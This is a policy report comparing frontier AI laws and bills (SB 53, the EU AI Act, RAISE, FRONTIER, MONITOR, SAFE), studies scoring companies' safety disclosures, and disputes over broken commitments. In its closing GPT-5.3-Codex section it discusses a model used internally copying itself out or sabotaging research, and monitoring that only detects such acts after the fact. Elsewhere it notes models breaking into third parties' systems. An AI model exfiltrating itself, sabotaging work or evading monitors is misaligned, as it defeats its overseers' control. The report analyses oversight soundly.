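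Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The act also protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report to the attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act. Late amendments removed this protection for contractors. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The whistleblower provisions may expose more poor testing than the published reports do, because staff may be the only people who see it.

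Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that skipped its basic report would face no fine under it.

A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. In the earlier example, a company earned an extra 20 million dollars by skipping a safeguard. Even if the company were certain to be caught, California would have to prove at least 20 violations to deter it with fines alone. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might treat one bad release as one violation or several. In practice the fine probably matters less than the lawsuit, which could make internal records public and give customers and investors an official finding to react to.

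### How a company's own policy becomes enforceable

The most important part of SB 53 is probably the provision under which a large developer can face a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework had broken a promise to the public, but it was unclear whether anyone could do much about it. Now the same conduct can be illegal even if the act contains no rule about the test or safeguard in question. The allegation, discussed later, that OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex relied on this provision.

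The approach saves the state from writing technical standards, but it puts the developers with the most demanding frameworks at the most legal risk. Suppose one company promises to run five named biology tests before every release, another promises to "assess biological risk using appropriate methods", and both release a model after running four of the five tests. The first company has broken its framework and may have to pay, while the second has probably done nothing wrong, even though it did the same testing. A lawyer would reasonably advise the first company to make its promises vaguer.

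A company can reduce this risk without deleting a promise, by adding phrases such as "where appropriate", giving executives more discretion, or moving the details into a document that it doesn't call its framework. A company may have good reasons to keep a legal document separate from a more ambitious policy, as OpenAI does with its governance framework, but a court might have to decide which of the company's promises are binding.

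Companies also face pressure to make strong promises. A framework must cover all ten subjects, so a company can't leave out, for example, the security of its model weights. A company that weakens an existing promise has to publish its reasons, which gives journalists and researchers something specific to criticise. A company may also want a strong framework to reassure its staff or business customers. It is hard to tell how much the law has changed what companies promise, because they were already revising their frameworks often.

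SB 53 has no remedy for a framework that is too weak from the start. The attorney general can examine whether a company did what it said, but has no clear power to judge whether its commitments were strong enough.

### What EU developers send to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how to do this.

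Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the act apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs and follows the Code has a recognised way to show compliance, and one that doesn't sign must show it by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The evidence goes mainly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office its safety framework and, when it puts a model on the market, a "Model Report". The report explains how the company assessed the risks, what it found, which safeguards it uses and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets summaries with sensitive material removed, and only as far as publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Readers in California are therefore entitled to more information than readers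 in Europe, but the AI Office is entitled to much more than OES.

The Code also covers more incidents. A developer should send an initial report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt.

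The AI Office has powers that no official has under SB 53. It can demand documents, and if these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also ask for access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model, which resembles McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms, except that this alert can lead to an inspection. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

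Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. If skipping a safeguard were worth 20 million euros to that company, about a one-in-thirty chance of paying the maximum would be enough to deter it (20 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.033). Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the chance of being fined would have to be higher, but the possible fine is large enough to affect the company's decision.

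There has been little time for enforcement, since the duties began to apply in August 2025 but the Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026. Even after a few years, the number of fines will be a poor way to judge the system, because the AI Office can ask a company for documents and persuade it to add a safeguard without anyone outside knowing. It could also fail to act on a serious breach without anyone outside knowing.

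### New York and Illinois

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers that developers should follow and publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is close to California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Illinois has adopted a similar framework that also drew on SB 53.

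### Three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each of the three federal bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who examines a model and whether a developer needs permission to go ahead.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The bill relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license.

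The July version split the checking into two jobs. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, an IVO would assess whether a developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would certify that the developer follows it. This partly fixes the weakness in SB 53, because a company that promised very little could pass the audit and still fail the IVO's assessment.

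Developers would also publish a report with each release, as in California, and report incidents to Commerce. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of 1 million dollars per violation per day. The federal attorney general or participating state attorneys general could enforce it. Setting the penalty per day makes a big difference because, with the earlier 10.5% chance of a penalty, a breach worth 20 million dollars would stop being profitable if the maximum fine ran for about 190 days.

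The July bill let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. The July bill would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the revised version doesn't. Even after the revision, Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

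Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which IVOs test models and the government decides whether developers may release them. Developers would have to make the case for release because officials could stop it by withholding approval, whereas under FRONTIER officials have to act to stop a release.

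Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI waited for the administration's go-ahead before releasing GPT-5.6 broadly, although no law required it to.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Under the proposal, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

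CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so if a model broke into someone's systems, that person would not have to wait for an official to act.

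Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but until the rest took effect, the Secretary would have to decide when to use them without the resident evaluators, who would be the best source of evidence.

### The case for trusting first and verifying later

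SB 53 draws its reasoning from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and asked for rules better grounded in evidence. That veto led to the working group that wrote the report, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely.

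*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest defence of the approach. They argue that lawmakers face an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose their reasons, and government bodies check what the companies say. Lawmakers can then write stricter rules once they know more.

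The argument is strongest where nobody yet knows the right test. A legislature that had required a particular biology test in 2023 might now be forcing companies to run one that every new model passes or that no longer yields much useful information. A company can update its framework in weeks, so a law that requires it to follow the current version stays relevant without amendment.

But SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. OES receives summaries, and the attorney general can sue, but the act gives neither a routine right to test models. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger evaluation system and that the government needs enough information about serious incidents. They call the act a "critical first step" and say it should not be the last. One member of the writing group has since joined OES and another has joined Anthropic, so the report's reasoning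 may influence both the state and a company the state regulates.

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups argued that transparency will "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They want the government to set the standards and independent auditors to check every company, whether or not it agrees. Their objection applies to SB 53 as well as to voluntary commitments, because SB 53 still lets companies choose most of the standards they must meet.

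### Private auditors or resident examiners

OpenAI has supported outside assessment in its proposals for federal law. The best argument for private assessors is that some can already do the work, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A specialist firm can hire quickly, work for several developers and compare their methods. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so demand for such firms should grow even if Congress passes no law.

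Supporters of IVOs also argue that the government couldn't simply do the testing itself. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says "the tests don't exist yet." If the methods still have to be invented, several organisations trying different approaches may make faster progress than one agency. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, makes a similar case in a statement on Capitol Releases, calling for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

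But competition may reward the wrong verifiers, because a developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to pick one that is quick, cheap and lenient. The government would have to notice which verifiers were too lenient and revoke their licences, which would require some of the expertise it was hoping to hire from outside.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, questions whether a new private industry of assessors is needed. There are only about five frontier labs, so the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently itself. The critique also notes that the blueprint treats legal liability for severe harm as a backstop but states it only as a principle. Without a workable liability rule, a company might lose little by ignoring an assessor.

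Unlike readers and occasional auditors, resident examiners would be at the company before it had decided what to report. They could watch a test being run, ask why the company dropped another one, and examine a model that the public didn't know existed. This matters most for internal use, where SB 53 gives officials only a summary. Jacobs makes the general point in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that no industry "gets to police itself". Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argues that a law should require them everywhere, not only at companies that volunteer.

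Examiners who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to see things the company's way, as capture theory predicts. Moving them between companies would help, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes them useful with each move.

### Cost, secrecy and competence

Money is the most immediate problem for any plan that relies on the government. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports compulsory vetting, says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. If CAISI spent all of it on five companies, it would have $3 million a year for each, to cover every release and possibly every important internal model. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for CAISI's assessment would have real force only if the agency could keep up with every frontier release. If it couldn't, it would have to delay models that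 might be safe or approve models it had barely examined.

Private verifiers would not solve this problem, because Commerce would still have to license them, read their reports and decide when to intervene. Developers might pay for the testing, but the government would need competent staff to tell a good report from a bad one.

The objection about secrecy comes partly from people who want stricter oversight. In August 2026, five Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration to complain of unpredictable oversight and "opaque standards" for judging a model's national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They also said that basic questions remained about Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews before release. If officials don't explain their standards, developers can't prepare for a review, and the public can't tell a safety decision from a political favour.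 Schiff, who signed the letter, introduced the MONITOR Act four months later. A licensing law could address the complaint by requiring officials to publish their criteria and reasons, but a licence granted in secret would have much the same faults as the present system.

UK ministers have held back for a different reason. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but in 2025 ministers repeatedly told Parliament that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. A medical regulator knows much more about the risks of a diagnostic tool than a general AI agency would, and a company that only builds models can't foresee every use.

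That argument works well for medical tools but much less well for biological weapons, because no regulator oversees a terrorist who uses a model at home. A better argument against compulsory testing may be that AISI already gets access by agreement. If testing became a legal duty, companies might hand over only what the law required and have their lawyers handle the discussions. The strength of this argument depends on how good the voluntary access has been, which the record of government testing helps to show.

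### The laws and bills compared

The entries for the FRONTIER Act combine the reporting rules and penalties of the July text with the main features of the revision.

| Law or bill | What the public sees | What officials see | Who can impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety frameworks, reasons for material changes, a report at each release, yearly incident totals | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports, whistleblower reports | The state attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
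| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, and the model itself if the AI Office investigates | The Commission, through fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, restrictions or withdrawal |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Safety frameworks and yearly reports from a state office | Incident reports within 72 hours | The state attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
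| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A report at each release | Incident reports, risks from internal use, findings of licensed verifiers | Federal and participating state attorneys general, up to $1 million per violation per day; Commerce can block a model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | At least whether a model has approval, since it can't come out without it | Results of tests by independent verifiers | The federal regulator, by refusing approval |
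| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | More disclosure by developers | Models before internal use or release, through resident evaluators; incident reports | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking a model; the government, through civil penalties; injured third parties, through liability |

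## Studies that score companies' published documents

Researchers were grading AI companies' published documents well before any law required those documents. Most of the grades are low, and they are easy to misread.

### The White House commitments as thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues made the most direct check on the eight 2023 White House commitments by turning them into 30 indicators that follow the wording of the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

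For the indicator "Report safety evaluations," the researchers took the safety evaluations in the White House text to mean tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or harm to children. Tests for toxic or biased language alone did not earn a company the point.

| Company | What the researchers found | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test results on cyberattacks and on a model's ability to copy itself | Yes |
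| Amazon | A report of tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Yes |
| Cohere | Tests for toxicity and bias only | No |
| IBM | A technical report that covers safety tests but has no results on such weapons | No |
| Adobe | Nothing relevant | No |

Five of the 16 companies earned the point for reporting a test. Reporting one was the only requirement, so a company could earn the point with a poor test or one that its model failed. A separate indicator covers the results of adversarial testing. Google did not earn that point because it described three kinds of outside testing of its Gemini model but not what the testers found.

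The average score across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which is information a company would also want to advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor access to their models. This roughly matches what the theory of unravelling predicts when its assumptions fail, which is that companies publish the results customers like and are slower to publish the rest.

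Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights. Their average score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results section. Palantir accounts for the whole difference. The introduction lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but a table of scores shows it at 100%. With 16 companies and three indicators, one company can move the average by six points.

A zero for this commitment may only mean that a company said too little. IBM sells security services of the relevant kind but scored zero because it didn't clearly say that it uses them on its own models. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about security. But each of the three points went to at least one company, so the others could probably say more without making theft easier.

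High scores can mislead too. The highest average, 92%, was for the commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images, but companies whose main models produce neither got all four points automatically. Inflection scored 11 of 30 points, four of them automatically. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 7 of 26, or 27% instead of 37%.

### What companies say about their own revisions

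Those scores describe documents as they stood at the end of 2024, and several companies have since rewritten theirs. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of a rewrite readers could learn about from the company's own description, such as a changelog or blog post.

Zhu collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether it uses "must" or only "may". A change to it is material if it alters the commitment's scope, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what happens after a given result. Zhu then sorted the material changes by how well the company's account covered them:

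- **Announced.** The account tells the reader what changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog said that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partly announced.** The account mentions the subject but not the change itself or its direction. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and it gave a doubling of the pace as an example. The next version dropped the figure, and the announcement said only that the company had "sharpened" such definitions.
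- **Silent.** The account doesn't mention the change at all. OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In the 2025 version, all that remains is the clause that lets OpenAI decide whether a release warrants outside evaluators. The changelog has twelve items, and none of them mentions this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's published account fails to identify. Only the strict version of the rate counts partly announced changes as silent. Companies published an account for eight of the 12 pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent.

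Strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Their 88 material changes don't count towards either rate, so xAI has no score. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate from 64% to 71%. But the 64% also excludes five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, the disputed one of February 2026. On the strict measure, its account of that revision left out 58 of 86 material changes.

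Zhu also found that, of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those are included, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. Counting sentences can't show whether the frameworks are getting weaker overall, because that also depends on whether the new commitments are worth more than the weakened ones, which nobody has worked out.

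On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. Companies therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but there is little sign that they omit weakenings more often. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may be keener to mention what they have added.

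The study has serious limits. Zhu, the only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded anything independently. Claude models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

The models agreed well with Zhu about which changes were material but less well about which ones a company had announced. On a measure of agreement that allows for chance, two of them scored about 0.6 on that second question, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. An extra round of checking cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate seems fairly reliable, while the lenient one depends heavily on how generously someone reads a changelog. Counting each section of a framework only once lowers the strict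 rate to 49%. Eight pairs from six companies are too few to show which kinds of account work best.

Anyone with both versions of a document can find changes the company didn't announce, but this is harder when the old version disappears. Companies replaced nine files without changing the version label or the web address, and two of the replacements contained material changes.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 requires only a justification, which can explain a revision in general terms and omit most of the details. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made any difference, but the rates give no sign that it has solved the problem. The EU's AI Office receives each new version from the companies that signed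 the Code of Practice, so it could calculate the rate for those companies itself.

### An index of transparency and an index of safety

Two other projects score companies repeatedly, so in principle they can show a trend. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. There are 34 indicators for what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 for the model itself, and 36 for its distribution and use. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this index and the White House study, which used a similar method, so the two studies are not independent.

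The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies said least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. They reported many safety tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

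The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, some of them very secretive. Companies had to submit their own reports in 2024, but six didn't in 2025, including Anthropic and Mistral, so the researchers compiled reports for them (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Mistral's score fell by 37 points, possibly in part because the researchers wrote its report.

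Part of the decline is real, though. Meta's score fell by half. AI21 Labs finished among the top three, but in 2025 it stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training, which it had reported in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, against an absolute standard, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

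| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

Six of the seven companies that also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) improved over the year, most of them slightly, while xAI's score almost halved. But since the December 2025 edition, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen and only Meta's has risen. The institute added indicators on military work and serious incidents after that edition, which may account for some of the drop.

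This index draws on safety benchmarks, lawsuits and news reports as well as the companies' own documents. xAI failed the section on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. But most of the evidence comes from the companies, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

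The index contains one finding that needs no inside information. Mistral and Zhipu both promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by early 2025, and the reviewers found that neither had a published framework in June 2026. A missing document is good evidence of a breach when the promise was to publish it.

### Who decides what counts

Every overall score depends on a choice of weights, and equal weighting is one such choice. Wang and colleagues gave each indicator the same weight. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outsiders who find flaws have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, the average score falls from 53% to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

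The safety grades also depend on how the areas are weighted. Existential safety, meaning a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, makes up a sixth of the total, and no company does well on it. Without that area, Anthropic's C+ would become a B−. People who think such systems are close would give the area more weight, and people who think the danger is far-fetched would drop it, a disagreement that evidence about the companies' documents can't settle.

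Some indicators also reward agreement with the scorers. The institute gives credit for answering its own survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of how companies are developing AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair point about ordinary business use, but customers who want to misuse a model won't add these controls.

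IBM got 95 out of 100 for transparency but only 53% on the White House commitments, where it missed points on testing for severe risks and on security. The two studies looked at different models at different times, but most of the gap probably comes from what they asked. In the transparency index, a company gets as much credit for saying how much water it used in training as for disclosing its risk thresholds. Someone worried about biological weapons would learn little from either total and more from the relevant indicators. These are easy to check in the White House study, which gives a reason for each of its 480 decisions.

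Scoring can also put candid companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing relates to its internal use of models, and it said that some outside tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks earlier. No other company got that recommendation, though some may do the same or worse.

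A good document does not prove that a company behaves well. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection groups, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that undermined it. This rule made scoring more consistent, but it lets a company earn a point for a promise it is only partly keeping.

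### Whether a score has changed what companies do

The clearest evidence that scores have an effect comes from the transparency index, and the effect is on what companies disclose. After companies scored low in 2023, the researchers asked them to submit reports for the 2024 edition and let them include information they had never published. Wan and colleagues report that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and that every company scored in both years disclosed some. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for about half their points. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

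The index very likely prompted the new disclosures, since the companies wrote the reports for it. But the index's own team measured the gain, and some of the new information was minor, such as confirmation that a company didn't use human workers to create training data. Much of the gain also seems to have been temporary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower in 2025, though harder questions explain part of the drop.

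The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index, all big developers, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have no strong reason to aim for a good one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and less on industry-wide incentives. If that is right, publishing more rankings will mostly influence companies that were already willing to disclose.

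There is much less evidence that a score has made a company safer. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies now answer it, after showing little interest at first. He may well be right, but he has an obvious interest in saying so and gave no example of a safeguard a company added or a release it delayed. Meta may be an example, since it rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework. But legal deadlines in the EU and the United States were approaching at the same time, which would explain a new framework at least as well as a poor grade does.

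Scores may do more through other people than through the companies. The 2023 transparency index contributed to the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in Congress. An older index rates technology and telecommunications companies on how well they respect their users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's research on its 2018 edition, which drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information they could use in their own work. A score used this way is what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, and it depends on someone else to respond.

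A company that dislikes its grades can also stop cooperating. xAI had answered earlier surveys from the Future of Life Institute but didn't answer the one in 2026, and it wasn't required to.

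## Cases in which outsiders alleged a broken promise

Scores give little information about what happens after a reader notices that a company may have broken a promise. Four disputes since March 2025 provide some evidence of who noticed, how each company responded and what consequences it faced.

### Google's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it the company's most intelligent model and "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", but also described this first version as "experimental".

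In July 2023 Google had promised the White House a report on new models more powerful than the industry's frontier, and Transformer pointed out that Google's own description put this model in that category. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had made similar promises at the Seoul summit and in a voluntary code it accepted after a G7 meeting in October 2023.

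Journalists noticed within about a week that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model and a week after Nolan and Kahn's article. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that it would also publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, found the safety information "meager". Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

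It's hard to know whether the criticism made the card appear any sooner, because Google had said it was coming before Fortune published anything.

A missing model card is among the easiest breaches to spot. It was harder to find out whether AISI or its US counterpart had tested the model, because Google didn't answer when Fortune asked. Nolan and Kahn thought this silence might also break Google's Seoul promise to explain whether and how outsiders take part. Google later confirmed that AISI had no access before the release.

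The politicians protested in August, five months after the release. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, lists 63 signatories from the UK's parliaments and assemblies, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. TIME, which saw the letter before publication, counted 60. Volunteers from PauseAI UK, an activist group, had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures.

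The signatories argued that Google had deployed the model as soon as anyone on the internet could use it, whatever label the company put on it. They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which governments and other outsiders test each model and when. By then the card had been out for four months, so the letter could only influence later releases, and the signatories could not penalise Google for ignoring them.

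Google paid no fine, because no law then required a model card, and nobody has shown that it lost customers. Customers who cared about safety reporting would have had few better alternatives. OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research weeks late, and critics had complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail.

A dispute in February 2026 was harder for outsiders to judge. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini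 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, the public had a model card for the wrong model for seven days, and only someone who followed benchmark scores closely would have suspected it.

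### GPT-5.3-Codex and one ambiguous sentence

OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026 and published a system card the same day. This was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating that, as Fortune (2026) noted, requires safeguards before release.

To prevent misuse by customers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran an automated monitor over conversations, and required identity checks from people who often used the riskier functions. The argument was about a different danger, that a model used inside the company might copy itself out or sabotage OpenAI's research, either of which would be easier for a model that is good at hacking.

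A note near the end of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains the disputed wording. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal use of a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards of this second kind. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

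If High cyber capability alone is enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI probably broke its framework. It was already monitoring its internal models, but it reviewed their activity only afterwards, so the monitoring could detect sabotage but not prevent it. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it argues that its protections are good enough.

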